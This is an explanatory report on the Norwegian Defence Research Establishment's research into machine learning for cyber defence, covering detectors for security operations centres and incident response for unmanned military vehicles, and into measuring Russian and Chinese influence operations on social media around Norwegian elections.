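# The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI): research on AI in cyber defence and influence operations

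## What FFI is and who asks it for advice

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI, from its Norwegian name Forsvarets forskningsinstitutt) is the research institute of Norway's defence sector. The Norwegian parliament decided to create it on 11 April 1946, according to FFI's anniversary magazine, *Proud past, exciting future* (2021). FFI answers to the Ministry of Defence and has sites at Kjeller, outside Oslo, and in the coastal town of Horten. Its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, lists 903 employees at the end of that year, 99 per cent of them civilians.

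Much of FFI's work concerns weapons and sensors. Its researchers helped develop the NASAMS air defence system, which Ukraine now uses, and the anti-ship missiles that the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg sells to allied navies. The institute also tests equipment, advises on what to buy, and supplies analyses for the Armed Forces' long-term plans. John-Mikal Størdal, director general until 2021, compared it to Q, the scientist who equips James Bond. FFI has also long been interested in computer networks. In 1973 Kjeller, where it is based, became the first place outside the United States to join ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Machine learning for cyber defence and the study of foreign influence operations are two narrower areas of its research.

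### How a study comes about

FFI gets its funding mostly by selling research. *Contract research*, its page for prospective clients, puts the externally funded share of its research at about 80 per cent. The work is divided into projects, which usually last several years, and assignments, which are shorter and involve fewer people. In 2025 FFI worked on 190 projects and 277 assignments, and the projects took up 430 of the 557 researcher-years.

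A research forum for the whole defence sector reviews new projects. FFI, the Ministry of Defence, the Armed Forces, the agencies for materiel and for buildings, the Defence University College and the National Security Authority (NSM) sit on the forum, which approved 40 projects in 2025. Each project then has a council that follows the work and, at the end, states in writing whether the client found the results relevant, useful and on time. FFI reports that these assessments were favourable in 2025. They measure client satisfaction, so a favourable assessment doesn't show that the results were correct.

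An outside committee evaluates the scientific quality of one research division a year, and journals and conferences peer-review some of the results. In 2025, FFI produced 51 peer-reviewed publications, compared with 176 FFI reports and 86 memos for readers outside the institute. FFI's own research managers approve its reports, which is a weaker check than review by outside reviewers.

FFI's clients differ a good deal. NSM, the agency for preventive national security, commissioned a broad forecast in 2023. The Ministry of Local Government, which is responsible for elections, has had FFI look for foreign interference in them. FFI's anniversary magazine lists closer cooperation with the Ministry of Justice on protecting civil society as a milestone. Kongsberg, an arms maker, is both a client and a partner of many decades. The client usually frames the question, so it is useful to check who paid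 for a given report. A ministry that runs elections, for example, wants to know whether someone tampered with the last one.

Civil work accounts for a small part of FFI's revenue. In 2025 that revenue was 2.17 billion kroner, of which defence-sector agencies supplied 48 per cent and Norwegian civil and public clients outside the sector about 5 per cent. The total was unusually large that year because of activities in support of Ukraine, most of which pass through FFI's accounts but are not research.

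### Advice without the power to decide

The Ministry of Defence (Forsvarsdepartementet) sets out FFI's duties in a standing instruction, *Hovedinstruks for Forsvaret forskningsinstitutt* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026. One duty is to give timely, independent advice based on research. Under the same instruction, the defence minister is politically responsible for FFI and can give it orders, and the ministry sets its goals. FFI's independence therefore covers the professional content of its advice, but FFI remains part of government, unlike a university or a court.

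FFI can recommend a new detection method or a new public body, but the ministry, the Armed Forces or another client decides whether to act. A recommendation in an FFI report is therefore not evidence of Norwegian policy.

FFI's funding also affects its independence. In its *Research and development plan 2021–2024*, FFI argued that it needs freedom of research to do its job, and that part of its income therefore comes as core funding not tied to a client. Direct government appropriations made up 20 per cent of revenue in 2023 and 14 per cent in 2025. Most of that fall came from growth in other income, as the appropriations themselves shrank only slightly. An institute that must find clients for most of its research has less room to pursue questions nobody wants to pay for, but client funding also means that somebody has a use for the results.

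Secrecy sets a harder limit on what outsiders can judge. About 80 per cent of FFI's activity is classified in some way, and so are about 70 per cent of its reports and external memos. For 2025, that leaves roughly 80 open documents out of 262. A method that looks immature in the open literature may already be in use on a military network, or FFI may have dropped it after a classified trial, and outsiders can't tell which from published work.

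### Why one institute studies both subjects

FFI studies both cyberattacks and propaganda because a state can combine them against another while staying below the threshold of armed conflict. *Teknologiske og samfunnsmessige utviklingstrekk av betydning for nasjonale sikkerhetsinteresser i et 2030-perspektiv* (Klepper, Bentstuen et al., 2023), a forecast for NSM, covers such combinations, which Norwegians call *sammensatte trusler*, or hybrid threats. The eleven researchers examined cyber operations, influence operations and economic pressure under this heading. They also covered 5G, quantum technology, space, climate and energy, describing technological and social trends up to 2030 that could affect Norway's security. NSM wanted the material for its own advice to the government for 2025–2028, and it chose the trends and the time horizon together with FFI.

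The first two are often parts of one operation. Before the American presidential election of 2016, Russian military intelligence broke into computers and then published what it found to try to damage Hillary Clinton's candidacy. The break-in was a cyber operation and the publication an influence operation. Cruder attacks can also serve to influence people. When Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO in 2022, attackers flooded several Norwegian websites with traffic to make them unreachable. Such attacks are short and do little technical damage, but Klepper and colleagues observe that they attract far more attention than the damage warrants, and attracting it may be their whole purpose.

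They also argue that a victim usually cannot know whether an attacker wanted to influence anyone, and that knowing would make little difference because the victim has to deal with the effect either way. Russia's sabotage of the Ukrainian power supply in 2016, for example, could have shaken people's trust in their government whether or not Russia intended it. A defender thus has to understand both the technical attack and its effect on people. FFI had already grouped cyberattacks and influence operations in its research plan for 2021–2024, reasoning that both are hard to detect and that it is hard to tell who is behind them or for what purpose.

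### Detecting attacks

Klepper and colleagues state that their report recommends nothing concrete because it was meant as background for NSM's recommendations. They do write, however, that digital security must include continued development of machine learning for detecting attacks, which comes close to a recommendation.

Such detection happens in a security operations centre (SOC), which is the team, tools and routines an organisation uses to watch its networks and respond to attacks. The team reacts to alerts, which are automatic warnings that some activity on a network or machine looks suspicious. Harmless activity can also trigger an alert, as burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, and this is called a false alert.

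A detector's precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks, and its recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert. A smoke detector that catches every fire but also goes off whenever someone makes toast has perfect recall and poor precision. Attacks are rare in a SOC, so even a low rate of false alarms makes precision poor. Suppose a system watches a million events a day, ten of which belong to attacks. It catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. Recall is then 8/10, or 80 per cent. But the system also raises about 1,000 false alerts, so precision is 8/(8 + 1,000), or 0.8 per cent. The staff must open more than a hundred alerts for each real one.

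In the 2023 forecast, the researchers argued for machine learning mainly because networks and machines produce ever more data relevant to security. They expected the software that collects this data to need learned models to find patterns of attack. They also cited an estimate that Norway would need 40,000 more workers with computing degrees by 2030, more than its universities were on course to supply. But they also named some difficulties. As ordinary users encrypt more of their traffic, intruders who hide in the same way become harder to pick out. Many of the better learning methods need data that an expert has labelled as attack or harmless, and in FFI's experience good labels take a lot of manual work. Universities seldom have real operational data at all. The researchers therefore wanted authorities and service providers to help each organisation train models on its own network, and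 to help universities develop theirs.

Several kinds of machine learning come up in FFI's work:

- A **neural network** is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. A phone that groups holiday photos by face relies on one; nobody wrote it a rule for what an aunt looks like.
- **Neurosymbolic AI** joins neural networks to explicit logical rules and facts. A bank might let a network learn what fraud tends to look like and add the written rule that one card cannot pay in a shop in Oslo and another in Tokyo within the same hour.
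- **Reinforcement learning** trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. A child learns to ride a bicycle in much this way, with staying upright as the reward.
- A **language model** is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write, summarise and, when given tools, act. The next-word suggestion on a phone keyboard is a humble relative.

FFI has tried such methods in its own experiments. It also takes part in AInception, a European Defence Fund project that develops AI tools for the cyber defence of military operations.

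Attackers can use the same techniques. In the spring of 2023, Klepper and colleagues mentioned that attackers could use ChatGPT to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. They found no consensus on whether AI would make it much easier to discover and exploit advanced software flaws, and advised following the field. By 2026 the strongest models had become far better at exploiting such flaws, so that part of their assessment is out of date.

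### Influencing people

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to change what a target group believes or does, often with the sender hidden. A small example is a café owner who writes twenty bad reviews of a rival café under twenty invented names. For operations that concern national security, Klepper and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires illegitimate and covert methods, unaware targets and a strategic purpose.

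Disinformation is false or misleading content spread on purpose. Giving a rival the wrong departure time for a bus is disinformation if the aim is to make them miss a job interview, but not if it is a mistake. An influence operation can also work without disinformation, as with the emails of 2016, which were effective because they were genuine.

The European Union uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) for coordinated manipulation by or for a foreign state. A foreign embassy that pays ten people to send a local newspaper dishonest letters about a new bridge under false names is engaged in FIMI, but a resident who sends one dishonest letter is not. The term excludes domestic manipulation, which is common. Of the more than 200 covert networks that Meta, the owner of Facebook, removed between 2017 and 2022, about two thirds were in the same country as the people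 they targeted.

The researchers forecast in 2023 that influence operations would become a growing problem. They reasoned that an operation on social media costs little compared with military force. Because the work often goes through hired firms or proxies, the state behind it also runs little risk of being exposed and even less of being punished. The researchers also pointed to three trends: sharper rivalry between great powers, public discontent over prices and interest rates that an outsider could inflame, and better technology. They said bluntly that Norway had not settled who was responsible for detecting and handling such operations.

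They also wrote that the internet and social media had made these operations more effective, but the evidence for this is thinner. Their most detailed recent case is a Russian campaign, uncovered in 2022, that aimed to weaken European support for Ukraine. It used 60 cloned news sites, 1,633 fake Facebook profiles and 703 fake Facebook pages. These figures measure the campaign's effort, but not how many Europeans read the material or changed their minds.

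A deepfake is synthetic or altered video, image or sound that shows a person saying or doing something they did not, such as a fake phone call in which a grandson's voice asks for money. In 2023 the technology was only beginning to be widely available. The researchers gave one example of what may have been a deepfake, a set of video calls in June 2022 in which the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna thought they were talking to the mayor of Kyiv. They were more worried about social media algorithms, which they believed were already letting disinformation spread. Social media companies earn their money from attention, so their algorithms favour posts that hold it, as provocative ones often do.

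## Experiments with machine learning for cyber defence

FFI's published experiments deal with security operations centres (SOCs) and unmanned military vehicles. Analysts in a SOC receive far more alerts than they can examine, most of them false, so FFI's researchers have tried adding expert knowledge to a detector and sorting alerts into related groups. An unmanned vehicle may have no analyst available because it is out of radio range or must maintain radio silence. For this situation, the researchers have trained a program that undoes an attacker's changes during a mission.

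### A detector with a rule

A neural network learns only from its training data, which may lack facts that an analyst knows, such as which machines are web servers. In *On the use of neurosymbolic AI for defending against cyber attacks*, Grov, Halvorsen and colleagues (2024) tested whether one such fact, written as a logical rule, would reduce false alerts. The researchers came from FFI, the University of Oslo and the Norwegian security company mnemonic.

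The researchers used part of CICIDS2017, a public collection of simulated network traffic. The data is divided into flows, which summarise the traffic between two machines with details such as how long it lasted and how much data passed. The part they used contained 168,000 harmless flows and 2,159 flows from two kinds of web attack. In a brute-force attack, the intruder tries one password after another. In cross-site scripting (XSS), the intruder plants malicious code in a web page. The detector had to classify each flow as harmless, brute force or XSS, and it raised an alert for either kind of attack.

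The researchers first trained a small, ordinary neural network as a baseline. They then trained a network of the same structure as part of a logic tensor network, a method that turns logical statements into training targets. Here the network assigns a degree of truth between 0 and 1 to P(x, class), the claim that flow x belongs to a given class. Three of the statements only repeat the labels in the data, for example that every flow with the label XSS belongs to the class XSS. The fourth is the analyst's fact:

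∀x ∈ NWS: ¬(P(x, brute force) ∨ P(x, XSS))

NWS is the set of flows with no web server at either end, so the statement means that no such flow is a brute-force or XSS attack. Training adjusts the network to make all four statements as true as possible together, but the trained network can still classify an NWS flow as one of these attacks.

| Attack | Detector | Precision | Recall | Alerts per real one |
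|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Network alone | 0.090 | 0.686 | 11.1 |
| Brute force | Network with rule | 0.155 | 0.622 | 6.5 |
| XSS | Network alone | 0.088 | 0.628 | 11.4 |
| XSS | Network with rule | 0.213 | 0.648 | 4.7 |

The last column, 1 divided by the precision, is the average number of alerts an analyst would open to find a real one. The rule reduces this from about 11 to about 6.5 for brute force and 4.7 for XSS. Grov and colleagues describe recall as largely the same, though for brute force it fell from 686 to 622 of every 1,000 malicious flows. They give only one result per detector, so it's hard to tell whether the fall is due to chance.

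The baseline wrongly flagged 8.4 per cent of harmless flows, and the network with the rule only 3.7 per cent. But about 1.3 per cent of the flows in this data were malicious, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic, so real traffic would produce many more false alerts for each malicious flow caught. If one flow in 100,000 were malicious, the network with the rule would raise roughly 6,000 alerts for each malicious flow it caught.

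A SOC could use the same fact more simply by leaving the network as it is and discarding any web-attack alert that involves no web server. This filter would enforce the rule without exception. The baseline has no such filter, so the experiment shows that the fact is useful, but not that a logic tensor network is the best way to use it.

In a longer journal version published in 2025, *Experimenting with neurosymbolic AI for defending against cyber attacks*, Eckhoff, Halvorsen and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and added a second rule, that traffic between two machines inside the network is never an attack. Precision rose from 0.066 to 0.154 for brute force (from about 15 alerts for each correct one to 6.5) and from 0.028 to 0.104 for XSS (from about 36 to 9.6). This time recall rose too, from 0.847 to 1.000 for brute force and from 0.929 to 0.964 for XSS. The main result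 therefore held in a second set-up, although on the same simulated data. The new rule would be risky in practice, because an intruder who had taken over one office computer could attack the web server from there. The researchers also acknowledge that their detector does worse than the best published ones on average across all classes of traffic.

Unlike a filter, a logic tensor network lets an analyst check after training how well each rule fits the data. When the researchers added an absurd rule, that all harmless traffic is a brute-force attack, the network satisfied it far less well than the other rules. An analyst could use such a low score to spot a mistaken rule.

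Eckhoff and colleagues report four other experiments. In one, a program sorted 1,900 alerts into six clusters, and a logical solver identified which stage of an attack each cluster represented. Only 290 of the alerts carried information that linked them to a known attack technique, but the solver labelled all six clusters correctly. It took about 97 seconds, and the researchers doubt that the approach could handle the 100,000 or more alerts of a realistic case. In another, the language model GPT-4 translated written reports of past attacks into logical formulas, and a solver checked whether a series of alerts could fit them. That method has the same problem of scale. Eckhoff and colleagues describe all five experiments as far from ready for a working SOC. In November 2026, FFI researchers warned that organisations have to use language models but cannot fully trust what the models produce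 in their own systems (Rognsvåg, 2026, *FFI bruker KI, men anser dem som innsidetrusler*).

### Sorting alerts into groups

Many alerts mean little on their own. A run of wrong passwords is common, but it matters more if the same user then logs in from a suspicious place. Analysts find such connections by searching for other alerts with the same username or network address, then searching again on whatever turns up. Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres*, built a program that does these searches in advance.

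The program treats each alert as a point in a graph. It draws a line from each new alert to the previous one with the same username, and does the same for network addresses. Then it removes lines that span too much time. For one type of attack, the limit was 30 seconds for usernames and 3 seconds for addresses. Alerts that remain connected form a group, which should ideally contain one step of an attack.

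The researchers tried this on 2,655,821 alerts from four detection systems, collected over eight simulated runs on a test network that imitates a small company. They write that most of the alerts are false, as in a real SOC, but their breakdown lists 905,180 false ones, about a third, so in this respect the data doesn't look much like a SOC's. One type of attack, a scan for hidden web directories, caused 64 per cent of all the alerts.

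They measured purity, the share of alerts in a group that belong to the right attack step. The graph method scored 0.816, against 0.304 for a simpler method that groups alerts by time alone. Most of that gap came from one attack, which smuggles data out through the internet's address lookup system and produced far more groups than any other. Without that attack, purity was 0.999 against 0.957, but the graph method still had a clear advantage in silhouette score, at 0.446 against 0.065. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups from the same attack resemble each other more than they resemble groups from other attacks.

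Two choices in the test make the method look better than it might on a live network. The researchers set the time limits separately for different attacks, whereas an analyst wouldn't know in advance which attack was coming. They also scored only the groups that captured real attack steps, reasoning that a later stage should filter out the rest.

That later stage compares each new group with groups from past incidents, so that an analyst can see what a similar case turned out to be and how colleagues handled it. It uses a graph matching network, a neural network that learns to measure how different two graphs are. The researchers left usernames and addresses out of the alert descriptions so the network would recognise behaviour rather than particular people or machines.

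The results are promising, but the test contained only two real groups for each of three attack steps, far too few to estimate how often the method would miss an attack. For two of the steps, switching to another user's account and gaining administrator rights, the real groups lay at average distances of 0.01 and 0.03 from the known cases, while the 36,681 unrelated groups lay at average distances above 1. For one of these two steps, however, at least one unrelated group was as close to the known cases as the real groups were.

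For the third step, a scan of a WordPress website, the groups held between 1,400 and 13,300 alerts, and the comparisons became very slow. The work grows with the product of the two groups' sizes, so comparing two groups of 10,000 alerts involves 100 million pairs. The researchers therefore sampled only 100 unrelated groups for this attack. Eckhoff and colleagues suggest using a faster, rougher method first, then running the full comparison only on the most likely matches.

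### Defending a vehicle without an operator

FFI began its work on vehicles by attacking a military ground vehicle to explore how an attacker already inside its systems could disrupt it. Kaasen, Grov and colleagues describe this work in *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles* (2023), first presented at a conference in 2022. They wanted to use the resulting data to design a way of detecting such attacks, and they argued that attacks which make a vehicle unsafe deserve as much attention as the loss of classified data.

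In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) studied the next step, how to respond to an attack once it has been detected. They used the same vehicle, an Estonian-made tracked Milrem THeMIS. Ukraine was due to receive fourteen, seven for evacuating the wounded and seven for clearing routes. A Moscow think tank has offered a reward for a captured one, so the researchers had reason to expect an enemy to study the vehicle closely.

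The researchers assumed that an attacker had tampered with a component before delivery, so the attack needed no outside connection. At random moments, the attack switched a part of the vehicle on or off. The first experiment covered the brake, the generator and the high-voltage system. The second added the vehicle's heading, its trajectory and a component named "noise". The defending program, or agent, could switch a part on or off, or do nothing. In the second experiment, it could also send out correct values for the three new components. None of these actions removes the attacker, who can strike again.

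The agent had to get the vehicle to its goal in time. It learned by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

- Each step with the vehicle moving earned 1 point, plus another if the agent did nothing. Any other action while the vehicle was moving cost 10 points, to discourage needless interference.
- Each step with the vehicle standing still cost 1 point, plus another if the agent did nothing.
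- Reaching the goal earned 50 points, and running out of time cost 10.

The researchers compared two algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table with a value for each action in each state of the vehicle. After each step it updates the value by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the new state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how fast the value changes, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Madsen and colleagues got good results with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which helps when there are too many combinations of states and actions to list.

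The researchers trained the agents only in a simple simulation, because THeMIS's own simulator runs in real time and needs one to two minutes per mission. Running 1,000 practice missions there would take between 17 and 33 hours. They then moved the trained agents to the full simulator and finally to the real vehicle. The results below are from the simple simulation, with a 10 per cent chance of attack.

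| Experiment | Algorithm | Mean reward | Mean steps used | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three components | Q-learning | −181.46 | 1,610 | 26 seconds |
| Three components | DQN | −107.67 | 1,587 | 23 minutes |
| Six components | Q-learning | −409.95 | 1,760 | 29 seconds |
| Six components | DQN | −262.22 | 1,742 | 24 minutes |

The goal was 800 steps away and the limit was 1,800 steps. An undisturbed drive would score 800 × 2 + 50 = 1,650 points, and a vehicle that stood still throughout while the agent did nothing would score −3,610. The agents clearly helped, but their missions took about twice as long as an undisturbed drive, and with six components they came close to running out of time. Each average covers only three missions. DQN did better in both experiments, but it also trained for more steps, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm is better. In a separate test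 with more frequent attacks, Q-learning did better than an agent that acted at random.

The researchers worked with the real vehicle for two days and spent most of the first debugging. The agents' commands reached the vehicle and changed its state as intended. The vehicle moved jerkily, picking up speed, stopping abruptly when an attack occurred and setting off again when the agent responded. Its tracks also reacted with a delay, so it behaved differently from the simulation.

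Madsen and colleagues count this as a success, and it does show that an agent trained in a simple simulation can control a real military vehicle. But it is little evidence of how well the agent would protect a mission. The researchers didn't measure whether the vehicle met its goal or compare the two algorithms on the vehicle. They also assumed that another system had already detected each attack correctly. With a detector like those in the SOC experiments, most warnings would be false, and an agent that acted on them might stop a vehicle that wasn't under attack.

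The experiment also did not address how to weigh conflicting concerns, the problem that had led the researchers to reinforcement learning. In their example, a flickering light may be secretly leaking data. Switching off the computer that controls the light could stop the leak but also make the vehicle crash. The experiment's rewards cover progress towards the goal and needless actions, but not secrecy or the safety of a wounded passenger. Madsen and colleagues expect such concerns to be hard to express as rewards, and perhaps impossible to model reasonably.

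### AInception and the need for realistic data

AInception paid for part of the vehicle experiment, the first rule experiment and the work on alert groups. Besides developing tools, the project is meant to supply a realistic military setting and simulated data for testing them. *AInception scenario and storylines* (Thuv, Enemo and colleagues, 2025) contains the unclassified scenario, which takes place on an invented continent with friendly "Blue" countries and hostile "Red" ones and moves from peacetime through crisis to armed conflict.

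Six storylines follow military forces in the air, on land and at sea. They cover both sides' objectives, Blue's forces and computer systems, and Red's cyber operations. A developer can use them to decide what a simulated network should contain and what an attacker would try to do to it.

This could help with a problem Grov and colleagues raised the year before. Public datasets for intrusion detection usually contain only events, such as network flows, and lack the background knowledge about systems and threats that neurosymbolic methods need. The scenario supplies such knowledge for an imaginary war. It is material for future tests and doesn't include results for any tool.

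### How operators experience automation

None of these experiments measured whether a tool made a working analyst's job easier. A study of Norway's national intrusion detection system, VDI, comes closer to answering that question. VDI's sensors sit in the networks of companies and organisations that are part of the country's critical infrastructure. In 2023, NSM handed the Armed Forces a new version that cost 500 million kroner. According to *Why AI and Automation Do Not Equal Better Security*, an article from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), the sensors mainly look for known threats, but such systems increasingly use machine learning to find anomalies, meaning activity that is merely unusual.

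Claudia Emilie Aanonsen, a senior researcher at NUPI, found in *Operationalising uncertainty* (2026) that anomaly detection creates new uncertainty and gives analysts more to interpret. Analysts know roughly what to look for when an alert is for a known threat, but an anomaly could be an attack, a new employee or a software update, and someone has to find out which. Most of the alerts are false, and one analyst described relying on a "gut feeling".

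The evidence comes from ten interviews, which *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes in more detail. Two of the interviewees were engineers who worked on developing the system and processing its data, and two were engineers at companies that subscribe to it. The others were an NSM deputy, a cybersecurity officer in the Armed Forces and four civil servants. None of the operators felt that automation had reduced or simplified the human work. Their view is worth taking seriously, but there were few of them, and Aanonsen sought depth rather than results that apply everywhere. The interviews don't show how many alerts the system gets wrong, or whether analysts would have missed more attacks without it.

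Grov and colleagues at FFI write that anomaly detectors often produce many false alerts and that good results on synthetic data tend not to carry over to real settings. They also cite research in which analysts misused or mistrusted machine learning tools because they couldn't see the reasons behind an alert. They describe their own experiments as deliberately simplified and unrealistic.

The disagreement is mostly about what better tools can achieve. FFI's researchers hope to put some of the analysts' knowledge into the software, as rules about web servers or as automatic searches for related alerts. *Operationalising uncertainty* gives reason to doubt how far this can go, since Aanonsen describes interpretation as never finished and what counts as normal as always changing. The graph method fits that account because it gathers the context and leaves the judgement to a person. The two rules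 about web traffic answer it less well. Eckhoff and colleagues call them elementary, and an experienced analyst's gut feeling would be much harder to write down as rules.

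## Measuring foreign influence and propaganda online

As in their work on alerts, FFI's researchers study foreign influence by starting with far more data than anyone can read, narrowing it down with software, and leaving the interpretation to people. The largest of these studies concerns the Norwegian parliamentary election of September 2025. In *Økende, komplekst og uoversiktlig*, Sivertsen, Lundberg and colleagues (2026) looked for foreign attempts to influence Norwegians in more than 22 million posts and comments from Facebook, X, TikTok and Telegram, dated 1 September 2024 to 14 September 2025. They found one foreign campaign aimed at the election itself and judge that it had no effect on the election.

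FFI did the work with two consultancies, Analyse & Tall and Common Consultancy, for the Ministry of Local Government. For the 2021 parliamentary election, the ministry asked only about attempts to affect the result, the turnout or trust in how the vote was run. FFI's researchers thought this too narrow, since a foreign state can erode trust in politicians without caring about any particular vote. From 2023 the ministry also asked about attempts to sway political debate, divide the population or undermine trust in the authorities, as Sivertsen, Buvarp and colleagues (2023) explain in *Kartlegging av utenlandsk informasjonspåvirkning på sosiale medier*, their study of that year's local elections.

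### How the researchers count and read posts

The 2025 figures for Russian and Chinese posts continue a series from the year before. Sivertsen, Buvarp and colleagues (2025), in *Bølle og bestevenn* ("Bully and best friend"), describe how they produced the earlier figures:

1. They listed 1,709 accounts that other researchers and journalists had already tied to Russian or Chinese influence networks, 1,039 of them Russian and 670 Chinese. The list covers official accounts, state-controlled media and "proxies", which support a state's message without any visible tie to it.
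2. They collected everything these accounts posted between 17 September 2023 and 1 September 2024, 5.2 million posts in all. Facebook and Telegram let them download data through official interfaces. For X they used scraping, in which a program copies what a web page displays, and for TikTok a commercial data-collection tool.
3. A program called fastText identified the language of each post, and open-source translation models from the University of Helsinki put the rest into English. About 67 per cent of the posts were in Russian and 13 per cent already in English.
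4. They searched the English text in two ways. A comparative search counted mentions of 244 countries and territories and their leaders. An in-depth search used 441 terms linked to Norway, including ministers, party leaders, newspapers, places and the 20 largest companies.
5. They examined the content of the posts that the in-depth search had found and judged whether it amounted to attempted influence.

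The researchers used machine learning to handle the languages and ordinary keyword searches for filtering. They decided themselves whether a post was an attempt at influence, based on what purpose they could reasonably assume behind the content and whether it was suited to changing Norwegian attitudes or public debate.

Deciding what counts as foreign influence takes a lot of judgement. The researchers call the EU's definition of FIMI broad and its criteria unclear, and they see no sharp line between influence and other communication. They thought the Chinese posts mostly looked like ordinary government communication and slanted journalism, but still classed the activity as influence because of what they describe as China's goal of global authoritarian dominance. A reader who doubts that premise could see the same posts as national self-promotion, which many countries pay for. Klepper and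 colleagues' stricter definition, which requires covert methods and unaware targets, would also exclude much of what an embassy posts under its own name.

Monitoring known accounts can't uncover senders nobody has identified yet, so in election years the researchers search more widely. In 2023 they ran four analyses. They followed the known Russian and Chinese accounts and traced who shared links to Russian and Chinese sources. They also looked for signs of inauthentic coordination, such as accounts sharing the same links together, sudden bursts of activity and similar texts, and for foreign attempts to cast doubt on the election. The null hypothesis was that foreign actors had made no targeted attempts to influence Norwegians on social media during the period. Good evidence of one such attempt would be enough to reject it, but finding none would not prove it.

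### More posts, and one campaign against the election

In 2023 Sivertsen and colleagues found no sign that foreign actors had tried to influence the local elections. Real Norwegians had spread the Russian and Chinese links, and the criticism of the vote also came from Norwegians. Two possible cases of fake coordination did not target the elections and were so small that they probably had little or no effect.

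In the following year's comparative search, Sivertsen and colleagues found 12,300 posts in the Russian network that mentioned Norway, making it the 50th most mentioned country. Finland, which has about as many inhabitants, had 23,189. Norway ranked 78th in the Chinese network. The researchers concluded that both states targeted Norway, but that it was not an especially high priority for either.

By the 2025 election the counts had risen, most clearly on the Russian side:

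| Period | Russian posts about Norway per day | Chinese posts about Norway per day | Chinese posts in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2024 | 31 | 4 (later given as 3) | 6 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 48 | 4 | 831 |

Sivertsen and colleagues put the Russian increase at about 55 per cent and the Chinese one at about 33 per cent. The Russian increase is large enough to take seriously, though a longer list of accounts can by itself raise the count, and the list grew by 324 accounts between the 2023 and 2024 rounds as outsiders exposed new networks. The Chinese increase is much less certain. The 33 per cent figure matches a rise from 3 to 4 in rounded daily averages, but *Bølle og bestevenn* had already put the earlier average at 4 (1,448 posts in 351 days, or 4.1 a day), which would mean there was hardly any increase.

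The change in language is clearer. The number of posts in Norwegian from Chinese accounts rose from 6 to 831, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN was looking for Norwegian-speaking journalists. The researchers take this to mean that Norwegians have become a more important audience for China.

Russian accounts had started earlier, with 6,220 posts wholly or partly in Norwegian in 2023–2024. The researchers had found none in the summer of 2023, but the comparison is weak because that study covered only two and a half months. Two Telegram channels also wrote 6,152 of the later posts. The researchers added both channels to their list only in 2024, so the channels may have been posting before then without being counted.

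Russia and China also have different aims when addressing Norwegians. Russian accounts try to weaken support for Ukraine and portray Norway as "russophobic", and they use the Norwegian academic Glenn Diesen and the website Steigan.no to lend weight to pro-Russian views. After the Russian ship Ursa Major sank, they spread the story that Norway had refused to rescue its sailors. Former president Dmitry Medvedev helped spread it, according to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector. Chinese state media promote China as an attractive destination and partner, partly through the Facebook page VIEW Norway and Norwegian influencers.

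The only foreign campaign against the election itself was #OpNorway, which a pro-Russian hacker group ran on Telegram and X. The group claimed to have flooded Norwegian websites, including the Conservative Party's, with traffic. FFI's researchers had not previously found an influence attempt explicitly linked to a Norwegian election. The result fits NESS's threat assessment from the June before the vote, *Stortings- og sametingsvalget 2025* (2025), in which Norway's intelligence and security services and the police considered intrusive interference by a foreign state unlikely.

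The researchers also found seven anonymous TikTok accounts that worked together to undermine three centre-left parties with satirical comments about Islam and immigration. These accounts gained significant exposure. Other accounts used the names and logos of political parties without disclosing who owned the accounts. Norwegians may have been behind all of these accounts.

In their summary, Sivertsen and colleagues give no figure for AI-generated content. They write that the lack of transparency on social media makes it hard to tell genuine content from fabricated, which suggests that any such figure would be uncertain. In the previous round, the two large Norwegian-language Telegram channels posted in large volumes at fixed times of day, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of automation. Such automation need not involve AI-written text, since a program can repost articles on a timer.

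### Why a post count does not measure influence

*Bølle og bestevenn* did not set out to measure actual effect, but its figures show that a channel can post a lot and have few readers. The busier of the two Telegram channels, pravdanocom, belongs to a network of Russian sites that pose as news outlets. It published 3,591 posts in Norwegian, which drew an average of 1.2 views and no interactions. The other, InfodefSCANDINAVIA, averaged 95 views. Of the Russian posts about Norway, 96.5 per cent were on Telegram, which only about 5 per cent of Norwegians used daily in 2023.

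Some Russian posts did find an audience. Maria Zakharova, spokeswoman for the Russian foreign ministry, mentioned Norway in ten Telegram posts, which averaged 1,011 shares, comments and reactions. It is possible that few of those readers were Norwegian, since Russian accounts also tell stories about Norway to audiences in Russia and other countries.

The number of mentions also depends on the news. The busiest day in the 2023–2024 material was 22 May 2024, when Norway announced that it would recognise Palestine as a state and Russian accounts mentioned Norway in 403 posts. Some of the other mentions were ordinary reports on sport and chess. A rise in the daily average can therefore result from more news about Norway, without any change in Russian intentions.

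Post counts can also understate reach. Seven TikTok accounts make up a tiny share of a dataset of 22 million posts and comments, but they may have reached more Norwegian voters than thousands of unread Telegram posts. View counts, in turn, don't measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who did not, and a collection of posts doesn't identify either group.

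### Hidden senders and closed platforms

FFI's researchers can count an embassy's posts because the embassy signs them, but most of the Russian network doesn't sign its content. In *Two layers of fog* (2023), Sivertsen, Lundberg and colleagues used a database of 80 official Russian sites and 2,606 proxy sites, which hide their link to the Kremlin. States also hire commercial firms as middlemen. In their local election study, Sivertsen and colleagues mention "Team Jorge", an Israeli company exposed by journalists in 2023, which had reportedly been hired to influence 33 presidential elections.

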